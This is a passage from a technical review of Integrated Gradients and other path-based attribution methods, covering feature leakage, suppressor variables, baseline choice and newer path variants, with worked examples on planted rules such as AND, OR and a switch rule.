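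These errors cannot be compared directly with attribution shares. A map that highlighted both named objects would pass, since artificial maps of that kind had an error of only 12 degrees. But a map would fail if it highlighted only the reference object, highlighted every object in the photograph, or spread its scores over the background. The results are therefore consistent with a diffuse map but don't prove that the map was diffuse.

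The model was also much less accurate than the Relation Network, answering 55 percent of the VSR questions and 42 percent of the VG-Spatial questions correctly. Many of the maps may therefore belong to wrong answers. Tan and colleagues report using 50 steps for IG but do not name the baseline, and the choice of baseline made a large difference in CLEVR-XAI.

They also checked whether the maps depended on the question. The map hardly changed when they computed it for a different answer to the same question, such as "right" instead of "left". When they swapped the roles of the two objects in the question, the strongest direction moved by 98.5 degrees on average. They see this as a sign of some sensitivity to the question, but the evidence is weak because two unrelated directions would differ by 90 degrees on average.

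The newer Qwen3-VL-8B answered the VSR questions more accurately than the older model, with 72 percent correct, but its maps were no better. The error of its best method was 69.5 degrees, compared with 61.1 for the older model. Tan and colleagues caution that the models may still represent space internally, because the test measures only what the maps show.

*AnswerMap* (2026) tested methods other than IG on questions about named objects. In Qwen3-VL-4B, a map derived from gradients and attention ranked the place where the model pointed above a random place 66 percent of the time. Three kinds of map based on attention alone did so 38 to 46 percent of the time, worse than chance.

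A study of chest X-rays provides stronger evidence about which region the model used. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, asked six models whether an image showed a certain finding. They kept a case only if the model was right, editing the finding out of the marked region reversed its answer, and editing the rest of the image did not. This left 1,880 cases in which the models answered without written reasoning.

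Xiong and colleagues then measured how much of the area highlighted by each method lay inside the marked region. For IG it was 46, 15 and 34 percent on the three datasets. Another method highlighted practically the whole image, so its figures of 39, 8 and 23 percent are roughly what an indiscriminate map would score. IG's percentages were higher, but at most double, and its highlighted area covered only 13 to 30 percent of the marked region. They conclude that none of the 11 existing methods they tested was reliable.

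The marked regions are parts of a body, often with blurred boundaries, rather than separate objects on a plain floor. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether IG confuses one object with another, but it shows that IG's maps can be poor even when edits to the image have confirmed which region the answer depends on.

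## Controlled experiments: how irrelevant features get a signal inside the network

Kim and colleagues' letter-rule network did not need the boxes, yet even its plain gradient maps highlighted them. The network must therefore respond in some way to objects that do not affect its answer. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) identified one cause in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* by finding a change to the training images that makes the effect disappear.

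### A digit and a meaningless patch

Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked vertically. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the right answer. The other contains a square with diagonal lines, which carries no information about the answer. The digit is on top in half of the images and at the bottom in the other half.

Shah and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, a simpler design without convolutions. Both reached 99.99 percent accuracy on new images. When the researchers blacked out the block with the patch, almost none of the answers changed. The answers therefore depended on the digit, but the gradient maps highlighted both blocks. The researchers found the same result with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

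The researchers then trained new networks on images in which the digit was always on top. These networks' gradient maps highlighted the digit but not the patch. Each image still contained both objects, so the difference came from where digits appeared in the rest of the training data.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. The gradient highlights the place that holds the evidence in this image, and also places that held evidence in other training images. Their measurements suggest that the stray gradients are not left over from the random weights at the start of training. On four standard image datasets, gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training, and uncorrelated with them.

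The networks trained with the digit on top learned to rely on its position. When the researchers moved the digit to the bottom, accuracy fell to about 55 percent, close to guessing. If a network ignores the bottom block in every image, the gradient for that block is zero, and this is the only case the zero-score property covers.

### Why the empty place has a gradient

A tiny example shows how this can happen. Suppose each block has only two pixels, a left one and a right one. The digit 1 lights the left pixel, the digit 0 lights the right pixel, and the patch lights both. Since the digit can be in either block, a simple network can treat the blocks alike:

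$$S = (l_1 - r_1) + (l_2 - r_2)$$

Here $l$ and $r$ are the brightnesses of the left and right pixels in each block. The patch adds $1 - 1 = 0$ to $S$, so $S$ is 1 for the digit 1 and −1 for the digit 0, wherever the digit is. The gradient is 1 for both left pixels and −1 for both right pixels, so its absolute value is the same in both blocks, even though deleting the patch doesn't change $S$. If the digit were always on top, the network could drop the second bracket without losing accuracy, and the gradient in the bottom block would then be zero.

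Shah and colleagues proved that something similar happens in a simplified version of their dataset. Each input has $d$ blocks. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by the label, which is 1 or −1. The other blocks contain only weak noise.

The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, in the limit of infinitely many hidden units. According to earlier work, if training such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier. For a given total size of weights, a max-margin classifier makes its lowest score for the right answer, over all examples, as high as possible. Shah and colleagues proved that one such classifier has a gradient of the same nonzero size in every block that could hold evidence, and of zero in all other blocks.

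The argument is easiest to follow with ten blocks of one number each and no noise:

1. One of the first five numbers is 1 or −1, which is also the label. The other nine numbers are 0.
2. Let $S$ be the sum of the first five numbers. Apart from a constant factor, the max-margin network computes $F = \mathrm{ReLU}(1+S) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-S)$.
3. For $S$ between −1 and 1, this equals $2S$.
4. All five numbers have the same weight in $S$, so they have the same gradient, although four of them are 0. The last five numbers do not enter $S$ and have no gradient.

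A network with separate hidden units for each position could also give the right answers, but the proof shows that spreading the weights evenly over the five positions gives a larger margin for the same total weight size. Trained networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved as the theorem predicts, with equal gradients at all five positions and perfect accuracy. The theorem proves that such a classifier exists, but not that training always finds it or that deeper networks behave the same way.

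### Networks trained to resist attacks

When Shah and colleagues trained networks to withstand adversarial attacks, the gradient maps highlighted the digit and left the patch dark, even though the digit could be in either block.

The ten-number example suggests why. An attacker who may change each number by 0.35 can change $S$ by $5 \times 0.35 = 1.75$, enough to turn 1 into −0.75. Adding up all the positions is therefore risky. Shah and colleagues conjecture that a robust network instead has separate units for each position, each with a threshold, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_i - 1)$. This unit responds only when $x_i$ is above one third, so small changes at empty positions have little or no effect. At an empty position the unit is off and the gradient is zero. They proved that this network's gradient highlights only the position with the evidence, but they did not prove that robust training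 produces this network.

BlockMNIST's rule is simple because one object determines the answer. In the letters-and-boxes test, robust training also improved the plain gradient mainly when the rule was simple.

### What carries over to Integrated Gradients

The theorem and the main experiments are about plain gradients. IG also multiplies by the change in each pixel, which removes some of the leakage. In the ten-number example with a baseline of zero, the nine empty positions score exactly zero and the position with the evidence gets all the credit.

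IG does almost as well when the blocks contain the noise that the theorem allows. At each point on the path, the gradient is the same for every block that could hold evidence, so the blocks' scores differ only because their contents differ. With ten blocks, an empty block's score is at most about 1 percent of the score of the block with the evidence. The theorem therefore proves that plain gradient maps can be diffuse, but it doesn't prove that IG maps are.

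Leakage appears in an IG map only if an irrelevant object occupies a place that could have held evidence and its pixels differ from the baseline. The patch in BlockMNIST and the boxes in Kim and colleagues' pictures meet both conditions. In the two-pixel example with a black baseline, the digit's lit pixel scores 1 and the patch's pixels score 1 and −1. The patch's scores sum to zero, which matches the effect of deleting it, but in a map of absolute values the patch has two thirds of the total.

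The multiplication can make leakage more misleading. Shah and colleagues note that the gradient may show digit-like shapes in the patch's block. With a black baseline, IG would remove the parts of these shapes that fall on black pixels and keep the parts that fall on the patch's lines. The resulting map would look more like one from a network that had used the patch.

Shah and colleagues also computed some IG maps for BlockMNIST, which followed the same pattern as the plain gradients. Both blocks were bright for ordinary networks, but only the digit was bright for robust networks and for networks trained with the digit on top. The evidence consists of example maps, without measured attribution shares. When the digit is always on top, both objects still fade in together along the path, but IG leaves the patch dark. An irrelevant object that fades in along the path therefore becomes bright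 only if the network also responds to it.

Occlusion maps, which show how much the output changes when a small square of the image is covered, also highlighted the patch, even though blacking out the whole block almost never changed the answer. The two-pixel example shows how both results can occur, since covering one of the patch's pixels changes $S$ by 1 but covering both changes nothing. A test that removes only part of an object can therefore produce a diffuse map too.

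Feature leakage plausibly explains why the boxes were bright under the letter rule. But random placement does not always produce diffuse maps, since IG mostly favoured the target in Arras and colleagues' randomly arranged scenes.

### Tracing a signal through a network with known weights

Training determined the weights in all of these networks, so it is hard to trace exactly how an irrelevant object affects the output. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) instead set the weights by hand in *WOMBAT*. Their inputs are molecules, not images, but the IG formula is the same. Each of their 14 networks detects whether a molecule contains a particular fragment. The input describes each atom by its element and its number of attached hydrogens, and each layer combines an atom's numbers with those of its neighbours. The baseline is all zeros. The networks made no errors on millions of real molecules.

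Matuszek and colleagues scored each map by how well it ranked the fragment's atoms above all the others, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. When the output was limited to between 0 and 1, IG averaged 0.999, and in 11 of the 14 networks it ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule tested. The plain gradient scored 0.5 because the output was saturated.

IG did worst for a fragment called Pattern 4, where 173 of 1,137 maps had errors. The fragment contains a nitrogen atom with three carbon neighbours. In one molecule, the nitrogen has a fourth carbon neighbour that is not part of the fragment. The network gives the right answer with or without this extra carbon, but IG scores it higher than two of the fragment's own atoms. The signal takes the following route:

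1. One hidden unit detects nitrogen atoms with four carbon neighbours. It adds up the signals from the neighbouring carbons and subtracts 3, so in the complete molecule its value is $4 - 3 = 1$.
2. Each signal is the product of a number for the carbon, one for the bond and one for the nitrogen. At the point $\alpha$ on the path, all three equal $\alpha$, so the unit's value is $\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3)$. It stays at zero until $\alpha$ is about 0.91.
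3. Beyond that point, making the extra carbon slightly stronger increases the unit's value. This increases another unit at the nitrogen, then units at two other atoms of the fragment, and finally the output.
4. The extra carbon therefore has a burst of gradient late in the path, with a peak near $\alpha = 0.98$. In the complete molecule the gradient is zero again, but IG has already added the burst to the carbon's score.

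The network responds to the extra carbon only in blends that do not correspond to any real molecule. If only that carbon fades out, the output drops to 0 partway and then returns to 1.

Matuszek and colleagues built a network to make this problem worse. The original network for Pattern 12, a three-atom fragment, gave perfect IG maps for all 9,999 molecules tested. The new version has extra layers that pass a signal on only if they also receive one from a neighbouring atom. Every atom in these molecules has a neighbour, so the answers for complete molecules stay the same. In the blends, however, the strength of the neighbours affects the output, and only 7.6 percent of the IG maps were perfect. This does not violate implementation invariance, because the two networks give different outputs for the blends.

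IG can also miss relevant atoms. For another of the hand-built networks, which has a more conventional design, none of the IG maps for 9,999 molecules was perfect. Inside this network, an oxygen atom has the same representation as the zero baseline, so IG gives it no credit, much as it gives none to a black object when the baseline is black.

Matuszek and colleagues make no claim about how common these problems are in trained networks. A diffuse map can also get a perfect result on their ranking measure, because irrelevant atoms can have sizeable scores as long as the relevant ones score higher.

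### Features that cancel noise

An irrelevant feature may also be bright in the map because it helps the network make better predictions. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses what statisticians call suppressor variables, features that carry no information about the right answer by themselves but help a model remove noise from other features. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) gives the example of background pixels that show the lighting level, which a model can use to correct the brightness of an object.

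Let the answer $z$ be 1 or −1, and let $\eta$ be the lighting, which is unrelated to the answer. The model receives two inputs:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The second input, $x_2$, can't predict $z$ alone, but $x_1 - x_2$ equals $z$ exactly, so the best model gives the inputs weights of 1 and −1. With a baseline of zero, IG scores them $x_1$ and $-x_2$. If $z = 1$ and $\eta = 3$, the scores are 4 and −3, so the suppressor, $x_2$, gets 43 percent of the total absolute score. Wilming and colleagues mistakenly include squared terms in their IG formula for this linear model, but they correctly conclude that the suppressor's score is generally not zero.

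This score is faithful to the model, since setting $x_2$ to zero would change the output from 1 to 4. It misleads only someone who takes it to mean that $x_2$ is related to the answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that the same confusion can arise with protected attributes. A high score for one may mean that the model is using it to remove unwanted variation from other features.

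Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the answer, which makes the score on $x_2$ a false positive. But their definition can miss features when a rule combines objects. Under exclusive-or, if each box is independently present in half of the pictures, neither box alone is associated with the answer, although the answer depends on both. Clark and colleagues also count a feature as important if the way the data were made links it to the answer.

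An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that many popular methods do poorly when suppressors are present. Clark and colleagues extended this work to nonlinear problems, using 64-by-64 images of T-shaped and L-shaped figures on noisy backgrounds. The noise was independent from pixel to pixel in some images and smoothed in others. With smoothed noise, the background next to a figure carried information about the noise underneath it, so a network could use those background pixels as suppressors.

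They tested 16 methods, including IG with a zero baseline. For most combinations of task and network, the maps were worse when the background noise was smoothed, and more of the attribution fell outside the figures. When the figures could move and rotate, an edge detector that did not use the network beat nearly every method on the smoothed backgrounds.

Suppressors are a likely cause, but the two noise conditions also differ in other ways. In the task with moving figures, the figure made up 57.5 percent of the mixture with independent noise and 37.5 percent with smoothed noise. Smoothing also removes sharp edges from the background, which makes the figure much easier for an edge detector to find.

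Suppressors are a poor explanation for the bright boxes in Kim and colleagues' pictures with black backgrounds. Those pictures contain no noise to cancel, and a box gives no information about how a letter looks. Noise cancelling is more plausible in photographs, because the same light falls on the object and its surroundings.

One remedy scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output over the data instead of by its weight. In the two-variable example, the output $z$ is unrelated to the suppressor $x_2$, so $x_2$ scores zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this idea to nonlinear models. Its method, PatternLocal, approximates the model near one input with a linear model, then measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output in nearby training data. PatternLocal outperformed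 the other methods tested on the images from Clark and colleagues' benchmark.

The remedy suits a reader who wants to know which features are related to the answer. But it removes information that someone would need to find the model's rule, because the corrected map leaves $x_2$ dark even though changing $x_2$ changes the output.

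## Changing the method: other baselines and other paths

If the baseline or the path makes IG maps diffuse, changing it should make them less diffuse. Researchers have tried many such changes, mostly to remove visual noise, and their results are also evidence about the cause.

### Starting from another image

With a black baseline, black pixels score zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows a map of a killer whale whose black parts stay dark, although the network classified the animal correctly. In the article's medical example, a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but IG gives it a score of zero if the baseline is also zero.

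Any other uniform colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour, so the article compares four alternatives.

| Baseline | How to make it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Most distant image | Give each pixel the allowed value furthest from its real one | It still contains much of the original picture, so it doesn't represent missing information |
| Blurred image | Blur the original | Pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change, so the map favours edges and fine texture |
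| Uniform noise | Give each pixel a random allowed value | Some pixels match the image by chance and score close to zero |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the original | Some pixels again stay close to their real values |

Averaging the maps from many random baselines removes the chance matches. Expected gradients is a version of this that usually takes its baselines from the training images. It computes

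$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random baselines $x'$ and random points $\alpha$ on the path. The user now has to choose a set of baselines instead of a single one, and the scores need more samples than IG's before they add up to the right total.

Averaging over baselines can also move scores onto the background. In the letters-and-boxes pictures, background pixels score exactly zero with a black baseline. But if the baseline is another training picture with a box somewhere else, the pixels there change from white to black along the path, so they can score. This usefully allows a missing object to receive credit, but over many baselines it can scatter scores across the whole background.

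On photographs the effect seems small. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) measured how much of each map's positive score fell inside the outlined object. For a ResNet-50, the share was 50 percent with expected gradients and 52 percent with IG. For a vision transformer, it was 44 percent with expected gradients and 47 percent with IG. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that averaging makes the background brighter.

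Other comparisons show that the best baseline depends on the images. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) used ROC-AUC, the probability that a random pixel inside a region marked by people ranks above a random pixel outside it, so chance is 0.5. For an Inception network on ImageNet photographs, IG scored 0.655 with a black baseline, 0.667 with the average of black and white, and 0.689 with the average of two random images. On retina images, switching from black to random lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.791. The baseline mattered far more in Arras and colleagues' rendered scenes, where using black instead of grey cut the target's share from 71 to 27 percent.

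Expected gradients did well in one test with a planted rule. The 2020 article describes a network trained on handwritten digits with a patch in the corner whose brightness indicates the correct answer. Removing the patch confirmed that the network relied on it. Expected gradients highlighted the patch, while an edge detector highlighted the digit, where most people would expect high scores. However, the rule involves only one feature, and the evidence is an example map.

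Averaging also helps when Box2 selects Box1 and the picture contains all three objects. Suppose the objects have fixed places and each is independently present in half of the baseline pictures. Expected gradients then gives 0.375 to Box1, 0.125 to Text and 0 to Box2, the same scores as Huang and Marques-Silva's calculation. Text's share falls from a half to a quarter because Text gets no credit from baselines that already contain Box2. The empty baseline therefore causes part of the spread in this example, although Box2, the switch, still scores zero with averaging.

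### The flat part of the path

In 2020, Miglani and colleagues measured what different parts of the path add to a map. For a photograph of a harvester, the Inception-v3 score rose almost entirely in the first third of the path from a grey baseline. The researchers then split the path for this and other photographs at the point where the score had made 90 percent of its rise. This gives two maps that add up to the IG map.

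By completeness, the scores in the second map add up to only 10 percent of the rise, yet that map was the stronger of the two. Over 2,500 ImageNet photographs, its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared scores) averaged 2.5 times that of the first map for Inception-v3, 1.8 times for ResNet-50 and 1.7 times for VGG-19. The second map contains large positive and negative scores that cancel in the total but not in a picture of absolute values.

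So most of the net credit comes from faint images, though much of the visible brightness can come from later ones. The balance varies between setups. In their 2026 measurements, Murphy and Shrestha found that IG collected most of its attribution early in the path.

Discarding the flat part improved the maps modestly. Miglani and colleagues removed pixels in order of score, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and measured the area between the two curves of network output. A larger area means the ranking separates important pixels from unimportant ones more clearly. The area rose from 0.249 to 0.284 for Inception-v3, from 0.146 to 0.171 for ResNet-50 and from 0.128 to 0.142 for VGG-19. The maps made without the flat part also changed less when the researchers added a little noise to the photograph.

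This removes noise from the map, but it can't correct credit that is wrongly divided while the output is rising. In the threshold example, where the network's output jumps at a fifth of full brightness, Text gets 80 percent of the credit at the jump. The output is flat along the rest of the path, which adds nothing to any object's score, so discarding that part leaves Text at 80 percent.

### Guided IG and Blur IG

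Any path can be written as a series of images $x^{(0)}, x^{(1)}, \dots$ from the baseline to the real image. The score of pixel $i$ is then approximately

$$A_i = \sum_k g_i^{(k)}\left(x_i^{(k+1)} - x_i^{(k)}\right)$$

where $g_i^{(k)}$ is the gradient at image $k$. In IG, all pixels cover the same fraction of their distance at each step. Other path methods keep the formula and change the images in between.

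Guided IG, the method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, changes the path to suit the network. They found that the gradient along IG's path is often about ten times as large as the part of it that points along the path. Most of the gradient then has nothing to do with the change in output. Such gradients would cancel over the path if they pointed in random directions, but gradients at different points tend to resemble each other, so the errors build up on irrelevant pixels. Guided IG tries to avoid this as follows:

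1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, select the 10 percent with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only these pixels towards their final values, and add gradient times change to their scores.
4. Repeat until every pixel has arrived.

The path changes pixels with large gradients only once their gradients have fallen or no other pixels are left to change. To keep the path from moving too far from the straight line, the user can add anchors, which are points on that line that the path must pass through.

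With a black baseline and no anchors, Guided IG raised the ROC-AUC from IG's 0.655 to 0.712 for Inception on ImageNet, and from 0.557 to 0.630 for a ResNet on the Open Images dataset. On retina images it scored 0.619, much lower than IG's 0.833, but rose to 0.863 when the researchers added 20 anchors, the number they suggest as a default.

An edge detector that ignores the network scored 0.606 on Open Images, well above IG and not far below Guided IG. A map can therefore score well on this measure without containing any information about the network.

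Kapishnikov and colleagues also devised a test that needs no marked regions. They followed random paths from an image through two other points and back to the same image. Reversing a path reverses the sign of its scores, so each pixel's average score over all such paths is zero. The mean squared error was about four to five times as large with IG on each leg as with Guided IG. This is direct evidence that Guided IG accumulates less noise, but a method that always gave tiny scores would also do well on this test.

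In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) worry that images along the path might contain features that the real image lacks. A path from a noise baseline can create new light and dark spots, and the network may respond to them. They think this explains the stray highlights in an IG map of a starfish.

Blur IG starts from a fully blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, so the user no longer needs to choose a baseline colour. In the formula, $x^{(k)}$ is the image at the $k$-th level of blur, so a pixel's score depends on how much sharpening changes that pixel. Blurring only removes detail, and a theorem from image processing shows that the Gaussian blur is the only filter of its kind that never strengthens a light or dark spot.

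In the ROC-AUC test by Xu and colleagues, Blur IG scored 0.738 on ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.710 for IG with a black baseline and 0.729 for IG averaged over black and white. On retina images the gain was negligible, from 0.828 to 0.831. Xu and colleagues note that Blur IG favours shapes, while IG favours colours that contrast with the baseline.

### Changing how much each step counts

Two methods from 2023 keep the path and change what each step contributes. Researchers usually grade such methods by insertion and deletion. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image, restores the highest-scoring pixels first and plots the network's confidence, so a larger area under the curve is better. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so a smaller area is better.

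Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, start from the saturation that Miglani and colleagues measured. Instead of cutting the path at a fixed point, their method, IDG, multiplies each gradient by the speed at which the output is rising:

$$\mathrm{IDG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\,\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

In IDG, gradients from stretches of the path where the output is flat contribute nothing. The method also takes more samples where the output rises quickly. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet101, IDG raised the insertion score from IG's 0.498 to 0.592 and lowered the deletion score from 0.181 to 0.108. Guided IG scored 0.547 on insertion and 0.155 on deletion. Adaptive sampling accounts for some of IDG's gain. In a separate comparison using evenly spaced samples, IDG scored 0.546 on insertion, against 0.513 for IG, and its score rose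 to 0.586 with adaptive sampling.

Walker and colleagues state that IDG is complete if the output never falls along the path, but the formula doesn't guarantee completeness even then. For the AND rule, $g_i = \alpha$ and $dF/d\alpha = 2\alpha$, so each box scores 2/3 and the total is 4/3, although the output rises by only 1.

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, locate the noise inside each step. They split a step into two parts. One follows the gradient, and accounts for the whole change in output, while the other runs at right angles to the gradient and leaves the output unchanged. IDGI keeps only the first part. If the output changes by $d$ during a step, pixel $i$ receives

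$$\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}\,d$$

The scores in each step add up to exactly $d$, so the method is complete, but it does not satisfy linearity. It works with the path of IG, Guided IG or Blur IG. On 11 ImageNet networks, adding IDGI to plain IG improved every reported measure. For example, the ROC-AUC range rose from 0.65–0.71 to 0.76–0.83.

But IDGI removes the change in the pixel itself from the formula, which is the factor that kept empty places dark in IG. It keeps the change in output and the gradients. IDGI does better than IG on photographs, but its map is more diffuse in the ten-number example of feature leakage. IG gives all the credit to the place with the evidence, while IDGI gives a fifth to each of the five places that could hold it.

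### Three methods from 2026

Newer methods make larger changes to the path. Spectral IG, from *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, adds the main structure of the image before the details. It treats each colour channel as a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to write the difference between image and baseline as a sum of simple patterns:

$$x - x' = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

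The number $\sigma_i$ measures the strength of pattern $i$. On the path, each pattern fades in during its own time window, and the strongest begins first:

$$\text{start}_i = (1-\omega)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right), \qquad \text{end}_i = \text{start}_i + \omega$$

The paper sets $\omega$ to 0.4, and $\omega = 1$ gives ordinary IG. According to the paper, IG introduces fine texture and noise from the first step, and the network's gradients respond erratically to them.

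With Spectral IG, the insertion score minus the deletion score on ImageNet rose from 0.16 to 0.34 for ResNet18, from 0.24 to 0.37 for VGG16 and from 0.19 to 0.38 for InceptionV3. On a dataset of flowers, it rose only from 0.318 to 0.322 for VGG16. Spectral IG takes about 16 percent longer than IG. According to the paper, the order of the patterns is mathematically optimal for reconstructing the image, which doesn't imply that the scores are faithful to the network.

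Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, define the starting point by the network's prediction instead of by an image. They use the prediction that gives every class the same probability. The path runs backwards from the real image:

1. Lay out a series of target predictions between the network's actual prediction and the uniform one. The square roots of the probabilities form a point on a sphere, and the targets follow the shortest arc on it.
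2. Change the image slightly so that its prediction moves towards the next target, with penalties for large or rough changes.
3. Add gradient times change to each pixel's score, and reverse the sign at the end.

Training never determined the letters-and-boxes networks' output on the black baseline. FRInGe addresses this weakness because it is designed to reach a chosen prediction at the far end of the path. It doesn't always reach that prediction, and many different images can produce it.

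For ResNet-18, FRInGe improved insertion from IG's 0.415 to 0.492 and deletion from 0.178 to 0.130. For Inception-v3, it improved insertion from 0.647 to 0.709 and deletion from 0.271 to 0.240. Its clearest gain was on a version of the insertion test that also checks whether the size of the scores matches the changes in confidence. There, the result rose from 0.443 to 0.597 for ResNet-18 and from 0.673 to 0.761 for Inception-v3. The older Blur IG still did better on ordinary insertion and deletion, but Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that the test may favour Blur IG because both use blurring. FRInGe took about 5 to 22 times as long as IG with 300 steps.

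Reveal-IG, the method of Murphy and Shrestha, replaces each image on the path with a cloud of noisy images. At the start, every pixel varies widely around the average colour of the dataset. By the end, it varies only slightly around its real value. The method follows the network's average output over the cloud and divides the change among the pixels:

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \dot m_i\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial m_i}\,dt + \int_0^1 \dot s_i\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial s_i}\,dt$$

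Here $G$ is the average output, $m_i$ is the centre of the pixel's distribution and $s_i$ is the logarithm of its variance. The dots mark their rates of change along the path. Completeness holds for $G$, so the scores explain a slightly noisy version of the image.

Murphy and Shrestha argue that IG's scores depend on whatever the path crosses, and they tested this with a function of two variables that has a single bump. They moved the bump around a circle, always keeping it far from the point they were explaining. IG's scores changed sharply when the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to that point. Reveal-IG's scores changed too, but less.

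They also compared several methods on the same photographs. This table gives the percentage of the positive score that fell inside the outlined object.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 49 | 42 |
| Expected gradients | 50 | 44 |
| IG | 52 | 47 |
| Blur IG | 57 | 52 |
| Guided IG | 58 | 51 |
| Reveal-IG | 60 | 55 |
| IDG | 61 | 54 |

The best methods move roughly a tenth of the score from the background to the object but leave about 40 percent or more outside it. Reveal-IG had a larger advantage on tests that use the sign of the scores. When Murphy and Shrestha ranked pixels by positive score only, insertion minus deletion for ResNet-50 rose from 0.076 with IG to 0.234 with Reveal-IG. Computing a Reveal-IG map took about seven times as long as computing an IG map.

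### Cleaner maps and rules that combine objects

These results show that the path causes part of the scatter in IG maps, because changing it reduces the scatter in the same networks on the same photographs. They don't show that the path causes the confusion between relevant and irrelevant objects. Most of the photographs come from ImageNet, where each has one labelled class. A map does well on overlap if it moves scores from the background to the labelled object, and the test doesn't check whether the map divides credit correctly between two objects. Insertion and deletion do involve the network, but they measure how well a map ranks pixels by their effect on a single class score.

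None of the main experiments in these papers uses networks with a planted rule that combines several objects. The closest test is Murphy and Shrestha's set of two-variable functions, one of which resembles exclusive-or. IG and Reveal-IG gave closely related scores on that function.

Without such tests, we can apply the formulas to the hand-written rules. The next table covers the picture with both boxes, for which the answer is yes under both AND and OR. Each cell lists Box1's score first and Box2's second.

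| Method | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| IG without the flat part | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| IDG | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| IDGI | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Expected gradients | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.125, 0.125 |
| Guided IG, exactly balanced | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Guided IG, Box1 slightly ahead | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Spectral IG | 0.005, 0.995 | 0.995, 0.005 |

The first four methods give identical maps for the two rules. They reweight the straight path or cut it short, but both boxes still brighten together and have equal gradients throughout.

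Expected gradients gives different totals for the two rules, 0.75 and 0.25, again assuming that the boxes have fixed places and that each is present in half of the baselines. But under either rule, the two boxes are as bright as each other, and most software rescales each heatmap to its own maximum, so the pictures look the same. Each total is the network's output minus its average output on the baselines, which anyone can compute without a map.

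Reveal-IG gives the same scores as expected gradients if its starting averages put both boxes at half strength and all the averages then move at the same rate. For these formulas, independent noise doesn't change the average output, so averaging over noisy images has no effect. This fits the result for the function that resembles exclusive-or.

Spectral IG separates AND from OR, but in a misleading way. Suppose the boxes are filled in and share no rows or columns of the image. Each box is then one of the patterns in the decomposition, with a strength of 10 for the 10-by-10 box and 4 for the 4-by-4 box. Box1 fades in from 0 to 0.4 along the path, and Box2 from 0.36 to 0.76. Under AND, Box1 changes the output very little because Box2 is still missing, so Box2 gets nearly all the credit. Under OR, Box1 has already made the model answer yes by the time Box2 appears, so Box1 gets most of the credit.

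A reader who knew this order could tell the two rules apart, but anyone else would just see one bright box in each map. The AND map looks as if the network only checks for Box2, and the OR map looks as if it only checks for Box1. Both maps are less diffuse than IG's, but they suggest the wrong rule. The same happens on any path that completes one object before starting the other.

Guided IG can produce this effect by itself. Under AND, the gradient for each box equals the brightness of the other. If Box1 becomes slightly brighter than Box2, its gradient becomes the smaller of the two, so the method keeps brightening Box1 until it reaches its final value. Box2 then produces the whole rise in the output. Under OR, the dimmer box has the smaller gradient and catches up, so the credit stays even.

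Under the rule in which Box2 selects Box1, the gradients for both boxes are zero at the start in the picture with all three objects. The result depends on which of the two moves first.

| First to move | Box1 | Box2 | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both together | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Box1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If Box2 moves first, the switch is set before Text appears, and the irrelevant letter gets no credit. If both boxes move together, Text gets an eighth of the credit, a quarter of what IG gives it. If Box1 moves first, Text gets as much credit as IG gives it, and Box1, which determines the answer, gets none. In a trained network, the order would depend on small differences in how the network responds to nearly invisible boxes, and the rule doesn't determine those differences.

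Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest using 20 anchors, which remove most of this instability by returning the path to the straight line at short intervals. But the anchors also bring back IG's division of credit. Each box gets between 0.47 and 0.53 under AND, and Text gets a share in the same range under the switch rule.

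## Photographs: where the scores fall when the rule is unknown

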